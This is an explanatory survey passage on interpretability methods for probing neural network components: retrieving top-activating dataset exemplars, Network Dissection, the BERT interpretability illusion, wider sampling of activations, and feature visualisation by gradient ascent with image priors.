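# Probing the parts of a neural network with retrieved, synthesised and edited inputs

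## What it means to probe a component with inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and training adjusts the weights used in these computations, which often number many millions. Nobody decides in advance what each intermediate number will track, so interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. One way is to feed the network chosen inputs, measure how strongly one component responds, and describe what the inputs that raise the response have in common, such as curves or dog fur. That description might be wrong, and how likely that is depends a good deal on how the researcher chose the inputs.

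The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, connect such "preferred stimuli" to later work on artificial networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, considered finding the dataset samples that most activate a unit, but saw problems with this and instead computed an image that maximises the activation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine strongest responses for parts of an image classifier, and covered patches of photographs with a grey square to see what changed. By the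 time Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* (2017), optimised images had become clear enough to compare with real ones.

Auditors of models want these tools because a model can score well for a bad reason. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) collects cases from earlier work in which networks learned to respond to watermarks in a photo collection, or to coloured band-aids in images of skin cancer. A test set with the same watermarks will not expose the fault, but examining what the network's parts respond to might. The tools are now used for this and for plain labelling. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) and *AnyBottle* (2026) both give an AI agent a set of real examples, an image generator and an image editor, and let it run the experiments.

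### A component as a function

Researchers can write the part under study, the component, as a function *f* that takes a whole input *x* and returns one number, *f*(*x*), the component's activation on *x*. Bykov and colleagues define *f* to start at the pixels and include every layer up to the component, whereas a textbook neuron takes its inputs from the neurons just below it. A statement about their *f* is therefore a statement about images. Because activations have no natural unit, they rescale each component's activations over a dataset to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 4 is then four standard deviations above the component's mean.

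Many things in a network fit the definition. In a convolutional network, a common design for image models, the same small filter slides over the whole picture. One filter at one position is a neuron. The filter's outputs at all positions form a channel, a grid of numbers that the researcher has to pool into one number, for instance by taking the maximum or average. The choice matters because one small wheel in a corner raises the maximum, while the average rises mostly for a texture that fills the frame. Researchers face a similar choice in language models, where a component produces an activation at every token (a word or piece of a word).

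A classifier's output scores are components too. Its last layer gives each class a raw score, the logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from maximising the logit than from maximising the probability. The usual explanation, which the paper does not treat as settled, is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is to reduce the evidence for the other classes, and an image that does this reveals little about the class itself.

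One further kind of component is something researchers add to the model. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild a layer's list of activations *h*(*x*) as a sum of directions, with only a few directions active on any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature. In the plain version its activation is

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *v* · *h*(*x*) + *c*),

where training supplies the vector *v* and the number *c*. The word "feature" is slippery in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it in use for single neurons, for directions and for nodes in a circuit, and puts this down to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Probing can go ahead without settling the matter, since each of these can supply a number for a given input.

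### Why the choice of inputs matters

Reading *f* off the weights would be simpler than probing with inputs, and this works for the first layer. A first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of pixels, so a researcher can display its weights as a picture. Erhan and colleagues note that such pictures often show pen strokes if the network learned from handwritten digits, or edges if it learned from natural images. A higher unit has weights on other units, which mean little to someone who does not know what those units do. Erhan and colleagues discuss a shortcut that adds up the pictures of the most strongly connected lower units, but they object that it skips the nonlinear steps between layers and ignores all the weaker connections. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, later read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, but this depended on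 knowing what the lower units respond to.

It is impossible to test every input. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Their training set held 1.3 million images. Most possible images are noise that no camera would produce, and *f*'s behaviour on them is arguably of no interest. But someone has to decide which inputs are of interest, and any description of the component depends on that decision.

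### Retrieving, synthesising and editing

A researcher can retrieve inputs from a dataset by running every image through the model, sorting by *f*(*x*), and looking at the top of the list. These top images are the component's exemplars, and they show what *f* responds to *in this data*. Exemplars have the great advantage of being real, but they are also cluttered. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose exemplar shows a bird on a branch, where the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. Bykov and colleagues plot the activations of an actual classifier's output, the "Siberian husky" logit of ResNet18. Its highest activations come from pictures with several dogs, which belong to the class "dogsled", and pictures with snowy backgrounds also score high. Huskies and snow tend to occur together in photographs, so the ranking cannot separate them.

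By synthesising an input, a researcher can look for what would maximise *f* even if no one has ever photographed it. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase *f*, usually under an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result close to what natural images look like. A researcher can also write an instruction and have a generative model produce the picture. This is a different sort of experiment because the instruction already contains an idea about what *f* responds to, which optimisation doesn't require.

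In editing, the researcher changes one property of an input *x* to get *x*′, then measures the difference *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) to see whether the property affects the output of *f*. In an early and crude example, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

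Like the grey square, attribution methods estimate which parts of a given input are responsible for an activation, but they often use gradients instead of making a new input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists them beside exemplars and synthesis as a way to explain what activates a component. They need an input to start from, so the researcher still has to choose one.

### Polysemantic components

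Many components are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to probe. For example, unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle common property might explain this and concluded that it does not, because the optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns.

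That definition depends on the word "unrelated", and deciding which things are unrelated is partly a human judgement. *Feature Visualization* also shows a neuron that responds to many kinds of balls, which look quite different but belong to one concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls such neurons "multifaceted" to distinguish them from polysemantic ones, and notes that the possibility that one unit might respond to several features was discussed as early as 1981. Polysemantic neurons are common but unevenly distributed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that their share grows with depth in InceptionV1, and that neurons in the first MLP layer (a fully connected block) of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic.

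A neuron can come to respond to several properties in at least two ways. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two properties, *a* and *b*. It could give each property its own neuron, or it could store (*a* + *b*)/√2 in one neuron and (*a* − *b*)/√2 in the other. Both neurons would then respond to both properties, with no information lost. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation like this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to make the point that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates. The other way is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, so the directions that represent them have to overlap.

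SAEs are an attempt to find those directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random SAE features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. A second model wrote an explanation of each, then used it to predict activations on text it had not seen. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, but this does not establish that they are the properties the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues point to SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score for an SAE feature should be interpreted with caution.

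A short list of top examples can miss half of what a polysemantic component responds to. If cat faces activate it slightly more strongly than cars do, the top nine images may all be cat faces. The description "cat faces" would then fit every image the researcher saw but leave out the component's response to cars.

### Correlational and causal evidence

Exemplars show that *f* is high where a property is present in the data, which is only correlational evidence. Causal evidence requires changing the property and seeing whether *f* changes. To find out whether snow raises the husky logit, for example, one would have to put the same dog on grass and compare the scores.

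Olah and colleagues also count optimised images as causal evidence, because the procedure put everything in the picture there to raise the activation. This seems right, but it shows only that these patterns can drive *f*, in an image that may resemble no photograph. They may not be what drives *f* in ordinary use. Olah and colleagues therefore also use dataset examples, to check how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it reacts to a second type of input. Zeiler and Fergus did a similar cross-check. The exemplars for one of their channels seemed to have little in common until they traced its activation back to the pixels and found that it came from the grass in the background. To validate this kind of tracing, they used the grey square on other photographs, and the channel's activity fell when the square covered the region the tracing had picked out.

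A second causal question, easily confused with the first, is whether the component's activation affects what the network does. One of the Zeiler and Fergus photographs shows a car with text on it. The strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to the text, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so an accurate description of that channel would not have explained the label. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read this property from the activations" up to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Claims about a feature's effect on behaviour sit near the top and require an intervention on the feature itself, such as deleting it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) treats the inference that a network uses a property because it is readable as one symptom of a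 general tendency towards false positives in interpretability research. Choosing inputs can establish what drives *f*, but cannot by itself establish how *f* affects the network's behaviour, unless *f* is an output score and therefore already the behaviour in question.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Images used to write a description of a component cannot also test that description. If someone looks at nine exemplars and writes "dog heads", all nine will fit the description because it was based on them. A test needs new inputs that could show the description is wrong, including inputs that should not activate the component if the description is right.

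*Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimised image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dog heads. A further set of images, optimised to activate the neuron while differing from one another, included some without eyes and one with upward curves. The paper then revised the hypothesis to "fur texture", which dataset examples broadly supported. One example was a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron, which the dog-head hypothesis would not have predicted.

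For a long time, automated methods stopped at the first step. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier systems, including one of their own, for mostly generating a hypothesis in one shot from a limited set of inputs. More recently, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs its agent to treat observation, hypothesis and validation as distinct stages, and to use causal or behavioural tests for validation.

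Tests of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 show both the strength and the limits of careful probing. Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves with varying orientation, curvature and background, and the neurons responded only near the expected orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners, the most likely alternative explanations, did not activate them strongly. When the researchers rotated real exemplars, each neuron's activation fell as the neuron for the next orientation became more active. They gave five more arguments, three of them based on the weights, but still did not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates a curve detector.

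## Retrieving the real inputs that activate a component most

Researchers usually begin studying an unfamiliar component by retrieving its exemplars. Papers often cover this step in a sentence, but it involves several choices, and different choices can lead to quite different descriptions of the same component.

### The algorithm

For channels in an image model, the procedure goes roughly like this:

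1. Run a batch of images through the model and read off the activation map of every channel under study.
2. Reduce each map to one number, usually its maximum or its mean.
3. Compare that number with the lowest entry on the channel's current list of its *k* best images. If the new number is higher, add the new image and drop the lowest one.
4. After the last batch, remove near-duplicates from each list.
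5. Crop or mask each remaining image so that only the region responsible for the activation is visible.

The choice in step 2 can reverse the ranking. On a 7 by 7 map, a small wheel that gives 10 at one position and 0 at the other 48 ranks above gravel that gives 2 everywhere if the researcher takes the maximum, but well below it if they take the mean (0.2 against 2). Nobody seems to have settled which is better. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It takes the mean over patches to pick the images from which it explains an SAE feature, and the maximum to get an image's activation for other measurements.

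*DUNE* (2026) ranks every position of every image separately, without pooling, so the same photograph can appear on the list several times. This helps if the photograph shows two things the component responds to, but the list can also fill up with neighbouring patches of the same object.

Near-duplicates are a problem because datasets often repeat the same stock photograph or boilerplate text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which deals with language models, treats two snippets as identical if they differ only in capitals or spacing, and keeps up to 12 distinct ones. That rule would not catch two weather reports that differ only in the date. Removing duplicates shortens the list, so it makes sense to keep more than *k* candidates until the end.

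For the last step, the researcher stretches the small activation map to the size of the photograph and hides the areas where the activation is below some threshold. *NeuronEye* (2026) displays its exemplars in this way. With the exemplar of a bird on a branch, the mask would show whether the component responded at the bird or at the branch. It may not show everything the component responded to, because a position deep in the network receives information from a large part of the image, and the hidden area may contain something the activation needed. A quick check is to run the masked image through the model again. If the activation drops sharply, the visible region was probably not enough, although the artificial edge of the mask could also cause the drop.

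### What it costs

Finding the *k* = 15 images that most activate each of 10,000 components, out of 50,000 images, takes 50,000 passes through the network. One pass gives the activations of all the components for an image, whereas a separate pass for each component would bring the total to 500 million. A graphics processor that handles 1,000 images a second would finish the 50,000 passes in 50 seconds.

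Pooling leaves one number per component and image, 500 million in all, which take up 2 GB at four bytes each. The unpooled 7 by 7 maps would take 49 times as much, 98 GB. The running lists take only 1.2 MB, because they hold 10,000 × 15 = 150,000 entries, each with an activation and an image number. Saving the 7 by 7 map with each entry adds about 29 MB and lets the researcher draw the masks later without running the model again. Updating the lists also takes little computation, because if the images arrive in random order, a new image enters a given component's list only about 136 times in the whole run.

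Anyone who studies the components later, including an interpretability agent, can then look up the exemplars. The 2 GB of pooled activations are still worth keeping, because they are needed to find images in the middle of the range, which the top 15 leave out.

### Network Dissection: matching components to a list of concepts

Fifteen images for each of 10,000 components make 150,000 images, too many to describe by hand. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the descriptions in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a dataset that combines several collections of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they checked which label best matched the places where the unit was active.

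For each unit *u*, they collected its activations at every position of every image and set a threshold *T* that only 0.5% of them exceed. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the labelled image and kept the region at or above the threshold, *M*ᵤ(*x*). If *L*꜀(*x*) is the region of image *x* with the label *c*, the match between unit and concept is the intersection over union:

IoU(*u*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ᵤ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ᵤ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

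Here |·| counts pixels, and both sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as *c*. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. If several concepts qualified, they used the highest-scoring one.

The activation threshold keeps all the scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. Suppose a unit's regions cover 0.5% of the pixels and lie entirely inside a concept that covers 5% of them. The intersection is 0.5% and the union is 5%, so the score is only 0.1, even though the unit never responds strongly to anything else. If the concept covered more than 12.5% of the pixels, such a unit could not reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ordering of the networks they compared.

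The method has an advantage over looking at exemplars because it uses every strong response in the dataset and measures every network the same way. Bau and colleagues used it to test whether single units are special. They applied a random rotation, which loses no information, to the activations of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

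Network Dissection's main weakness is that it takes its labels from a fixed list. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version, gives the total as 1,197 classes, and a unit that responds to anything else gets a poor score or a misleading name. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" when a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues also showed people 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether the label described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in its first, where Broden had too few colours and textures to describe the units well. For labels written by humans, the figures were 91% and 82%.

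Giving each unit its single best label also hides polysemantic units. InceptionV1's unit for cat faces and car fronts, for example, would have been labelled with only one of the two. More recent systems usually have a language model write the description, which removes the need for a list of concepts but makes the result depend on the examples the model receives.

### What the top of the list leaves out

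Those examples are often just the top few, which may all come from one of a polysemantic component's meanings. To see how much they can leave out, take an invented component with these activations on 50,000 photographs:

| Activation | Number of images | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 40 | 40 cat faces |
| 6 to 9 | 460 | 400 cat faces, 60 car fronts |
| 3 to 6 | 1,500 | 300 cat faces, 1,200 car fronts |
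| above 0, below 3 | 8,000 | fur, headlights, assorted round objects |
| 0 | 40,000 | everything else |

The top 15 images, 0.15% of those that activate the component at all, are all cat faces. But of the 2,000 images with an activation above 3, 1,260 show cars and only 740 show cats, so the description "cat faces" would miss most of the component's substantial responses. Raising *k* helps only slowly, since the top 40 are still all cats and the top 100 would include about eight cars, assuming an even mix within the 6-to-9 band.

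Exemplars cannot show whether later layers react only to activations above 9. If they do, the cars make no difference to the model's behaviour. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a component by the inputs that activate it most ignores inputs that activate it moderately or lower its activation. Ignoring inputs that lower the activation matters most for components that can take negative values, such as a classifier's logits.

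The list also depends on the dataset. If the 50,000 photographs had come from traffic cameras, the same component's exemplars would all be cars. Sometimes the dataset doesn't contain the component's preferred input at all. Bykov and colleagues describe an example in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions and whose training data is not public. One unit's optimised image suggested *Star Wars*, but they looked for its exemplars in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, which contains no *Star Wars* pictures, so the results pointed to the wrong concept.

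### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how large this effect can be by changing the dataset and keeping the model the same. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes at a special token representing the whole sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and found the sentences that activated it most.

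The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. Those from the novels described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket. Each list alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron.

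To find out whether this was typical, the team looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others contained the ten that most activated one of 33 random directions (weighted mixtures of all the neurons), and 29 sets contained random sentences. Two people annotated each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences, but they did not carry over from one dataset to another. Each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The study is small, with only 5 to 12 top-activating sets of either kind per dataset, so the overall contrast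 is much more reliable than the percentages for any single dataset.

The result for random directions is arguably more damaging. If an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces as coherent a list as a single neuron, a coherent list is poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. This seems to conflict with the AlexNet rotation result, but the two tests used different criteria as well as different models. Network Dissection requires a match with a listed concept across a large labelled dataset, whereas the BERT annotators could name any property shared by at least three of ten sentences.

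Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT places sentences with similar content near each other, so the sentences furthest along a given direction are often neighbours and share a topic, but that topic need not become steadily more common along the direction. Consistent with this, the distances between a direction's top sentences were closer to nearest-neighbour distances when the direction showed a pattern than when it did not. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, which a simple linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so each dataset has different sentences at its edge.

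Two other factors contribute to the illusion. The most unusual 1% of Quora sentences fill 48% of the places on Quora's top-ten lists, although the illusion persisted when the team removed them. The annotators also had very different standards. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something consistently across datasets. The team also counted how often individual words occurred at five successive levels of a neuron's activation. For any single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs. For 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. But a list of ten sentences is a bad way to find what a neuron tracks, because the sentences usually have other things in common too. Ordinary polysemanticity may also explain part of the effect. A neuron with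 three unrelated meanings could show different ones in different datasets, which arguably isn't an illusion.

### Sampling more widely

One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives 40 examples from different quantiles to the model that writes the description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

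For the invented component, each quartile would hold 2,500 images, and the top one would contain all 2,000 images with activations above 3. Five random images from that quartile would include at least one car 97% of the time, which is a big improvement. But the other 15 images would all have activations below 3, where the component responds only weakly. Dividing the range of activation values into equal parts would spread the examples better, but some parts might hold hardly any images.

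Other selection rules help less than one might hope:

- Bykov and colleagues split the dataset into separate blocks and take the strongest image from each. In one experiment they used blocks of 500 images and 100 exemplars per component. This yields a proper statistical sample of extreme activations, but the best of 500 is still extreme. For the invented component, 100 such images would include about nine cars, hardly more than the plain top 100.
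- *DUNE* relies on a larger *k*, since a polysemantic unit's different concepts should all show up among the regions that activate it most. With the invented component, *k* would have to be in the hundreds before cars made up even a tenth of the list.
- *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) picks out neurons by the ratio of the 99th percentile of their activations to the median, on the idea that a high ratio marks a selective neuron, and then takes 20 samples for each. The invented component has a 99th percentile of 6 and a median of 0, so it would count as extremely selective, cats, cars and all.

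The inputs that should not activate the component also need careful choosing. The description "animals" fits all 15 cat faces. Dog faces would show that it is too broad, but random photographs of kitchens and beaches would do little to show this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tests descriptions on two kinds of inactive text: random examples, and harder ones where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Both kinds come from articles that were not used to write the descriptions.

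*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests people on near misses. Annotators read a description of a feature and then two texts on similar subjects, and have to say which text strongly activates the feature and which doesn't activate it at all. Guessing would get 25 out of 50 right on average. With descriptions from Activation Oracles, one of the methods compared, the annotators averaged 31.67, so near misses can be hard to tell apart even with a description.

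Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using several datasets. In response, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its text from the Pile, a large mixture of smaller collections, and checks that each set of top prompts comes from at least two of those collections. It also argues that the neurons it studies, which promote one particular next token, are less likely to change meaning between datasets. Requiring only two collections is a weak check, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

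In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested most directly how much these choices matter. They had a language model describe SAE features from two other language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activations. They then repeated the process, changing one thing at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. For each change they calculated a reliability coefficient, which is close to 1 if every feature keeps its score and close to 0 if the new scores are unrelated to the earlier ones.

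With one common scoring method on Pythia, rewording the descriptions gave a coefficient of 0.86, changing the corpus gave 0.03, and drawing different examples from the same corpus gave −0.02. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. A more stable scoring method raised the two low coefficients to only 0.15 and 0.18. Scores averaged over many features varied much less, so a paper that reports only averages would hide the problem.

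Some disagreement between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should look different on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found disagreement between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text. Finding examples can also be difficult. In their samples, 258 of the Pythia features had at least one activating example in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia, and requiring exactly ten examples cut the number of usable Apertus features by 51%. Each sample held only 320,000 tokens, so a larger search might give more stable results. They recommend that papers state the corpus, how many examples they used, how they selected them, and whether they tried more than one draw.

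### Showing where the activation occurs

The same exemplars can also lead to different descriptions depending on how the researcher displays them. For text, researchers usually show a short window and mark the important tokens. *SAEVerbalizer* shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the most strongly activating token, and marks that token and any stretch that reaches 60% of its activation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* marks the activating tokens and lists their activation strengths after the example. Its windows are 32 tokens long, and the paper predicts poor results on features that depend on longer contexts.

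Chiaburu and colleagues first turn images into text. They divide each image into a grid, have a model caption every cell, and give a language model each caption with its cell's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The size of the cells strongly affects the explanations. The language model doesn't receive the image itself, so its description cannot include a texture that the captions don't mention.

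In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared exemplars with and without heatmaps for models that take both images and text. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to five of the top image-and-text samples for an SAE feature and asked it to describe the feature in one sentence. They then asked it to pick the samples in a new set that fitted the description, and computed F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if GPT-4o-mini picks most of the right samples and few wrong ones. Laying heatmaps over the images typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

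That is a large gain for a change of display, but there are reasons for caution. Batra and colleagues describe it as an early result. The heatmaps show where the model's most relevant attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) are directed, rather than the feature's own activation. The test samples also had heatmaps, so the higher score might reflect better descriptions, an easier test, or both.

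A heatmap on the image also cannot show that the feature was responding to the text. To check this, Batra and colleagues took the top samples for features that seemed to track spatial relations and replaced the questions with neutral instructions, such as to describe how the items are arranged. About 60% of the features passed, under a lenient threshold that required an activation above 0.01 on at least one neutral instruction. The rest had presumably been responding to words like "left" and "above" in the questions.

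Batra and colleagues then tried the reverse on the features they report, keeping the text and replacing the image with plain grey. Features for reading text in images lost 37% of their activation on average, but spatial features lost only 8%. The researchers take these drops as confirmation that the features depend on the image. That conclusion seems too strong for the spatial features, which kept 92% of their activation with the grey image.

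## Synthesising an image by optimisation

Feature visualisation, which many papers call activation maximisation, is not limited to what a dataset contains, but it requires access to the model's weights. Without an image prior, the result is usually unrecognisable, but every prior also influences what appears in the picture.

### The objective, and a case with an exact answer

The researcher looks for the image

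*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [*f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)].

The regulariser *R*(*x*) is large for images the researcher considers unnatural, and λ sets how heavily it counts against the activation.

For example, a component with two inputs might compute *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, so its weights are *w* = (3, 4). Without a constraint there is no best input, because doubling *x* doubles the activation. If *x* must stay in the unit ball (|*x*| ≤ 1), the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as *w* and gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the researcher uses the penalty *R*(*x*) = |*x*|² instead, the gradient of the objective is *w* − 2λ*x*, which is zero at *x*\* = *w*/(2λ). For λ = 2.5 this is (0.6, 0.8) again. For λ = 0.25 it is (6, 8), with an activation of 50, so the size of the activation depends on the penalty as much as on the component.

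The input that produces the highest activation need not resemble any real one. Suppose *x*₁ measures how much car an image contains and *x*₂ how much cat, and every photograph in the dataset shows either a car, (1, 0), or a cat, (0, 1). The car photographs have an activation of 3 and the cat photographs have an activation of 4. The optimum has the same length as they do but an activation of 5, and it shows a blend of car and cat that appears in none of the photographs. *f* does respond most to this blend, but someone who saw only the optimised image might conclude that the component detects hybrids, when in practice it responds to a car or a cat alone.

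### Climbing from noise

For a real network, nobody can solve the equation by hand. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the problem is generally non-convex, which means that it can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent finds only a nearby one. *SALVE* (2025), which applies the technique to SAE features of image models, follows a typical recipe:

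1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Transform it slightly at random (*SALVE* pads, shifts, scales, rotates and crops it).
3. Run the result through the model and read off the activation.
4. Compute the gradient of *f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) with respect to every pixel, which measures how the objective would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The model's weights stay fixed.
5. Move every pixel a small step η in the direction of its gradient.
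6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation reaches a target or after a set number of steps.

Take the two-input component with λ = 2.5, η = 0.1 and no random transformations. Starting at (−0.2, 0.1), the input moves to (0.2, 0.45), then (0.4, 0.625), then (0.5, 0.7125). The activation rises from −0.2 to 2.4, 3.7 and 4.35, and each step halves the distance to the optimum. If η were above 0.4, each step would overshoot the optimum by more than the last. For real networks, researchers find a workable step size by trial and error.

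### Why plain ascent produces noise

Nguyen and colleagues used optimisation without an image prior to produce an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

Part of the reason is that an image has so many pixels. A linear component might read all 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting every number by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 30. A shift ten times as large, confined to a 50 by 50 patch, raises it by only 15. A barely visible change across the whole image therefore has twice the effect of an obvious one in a small area, and gradient ascent changes all the pixels at once. Adversarial examples rely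 on the same sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after slight changes.

This does not explain why the noise is so fine. According to *Feature Visualization*, nobody fully understands why, but layers that skip pixels seem to be an important cause. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row falls inside two of the filter's windows and the others fall inside one. In two dimensions, a pixel can fall inside one, two or four windows. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all its windows, so it tends to be stronger on a regular grid, whatever the component responds to. Each layer of this kind adds its own grid to the gradient, and optimisation transfers these grids to the image.

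### Penalties, transformations and Fourier coordinates

The simplest penalty, |*x*|², keeps pixel values from becoming extreme. Nguyen and colleagues show that it amounts to assuming images follow a bell curve centred on the average image. This is a weak assumption, since noise and a photograph with the same |*x*|² receive the same penalty.

Penalising total variation reduces the noise more directly. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress real edges and fine textures such as fur, which may be what the component responds to. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, helps a little.

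Randomly jittering, rotating and scaling the image before each optimisation step favours patterns that do not depend on exact pixel positions. For example, shifting a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its bright and dark squares, so a pattern that raised the activation now lowers it. The same shift hardly changes a picture of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective. They have to stay small, because a large rotation, for example, would change the orientation that a curve detector responds to.

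Fourier parameterisation changes the coordinates but not the objective. Any image is a sum of waves, so the researcher can adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Photographs have most of their energy in coarse waves, so the method multiplies each adjustable number by a factor that is larger for coarser waves, such as 1/*k* for a wave that repeats *k* times across the image. This factor enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the numbers become an image, so plain gradient ascent changes wave *k* at a rate proportional to 1/*k*². If the activation is equally sensitive to a wave with *k* = 2 and one with *k* = 20, the coarse wave grows 100 times as fast. The peaks of *f* stay the same, but the ascent tends to end on a different one than it would if the researcher adjusted pixels. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently increases it.

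Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, but a gradient can push them apart and produce garish hues. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and uses the Cholesky decomposition, a matrix factorisation, to obtain uncorrelated colour coordinates.

These techniques make local patterns look more natural but do little for the overall layout. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" with several fragments of pepper scattered around the frame. The network may never have learned what a whole pepper looks like, or adding more shiny green skin may be the easiest way to raise the score. The image alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

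### Choosing what to maximise

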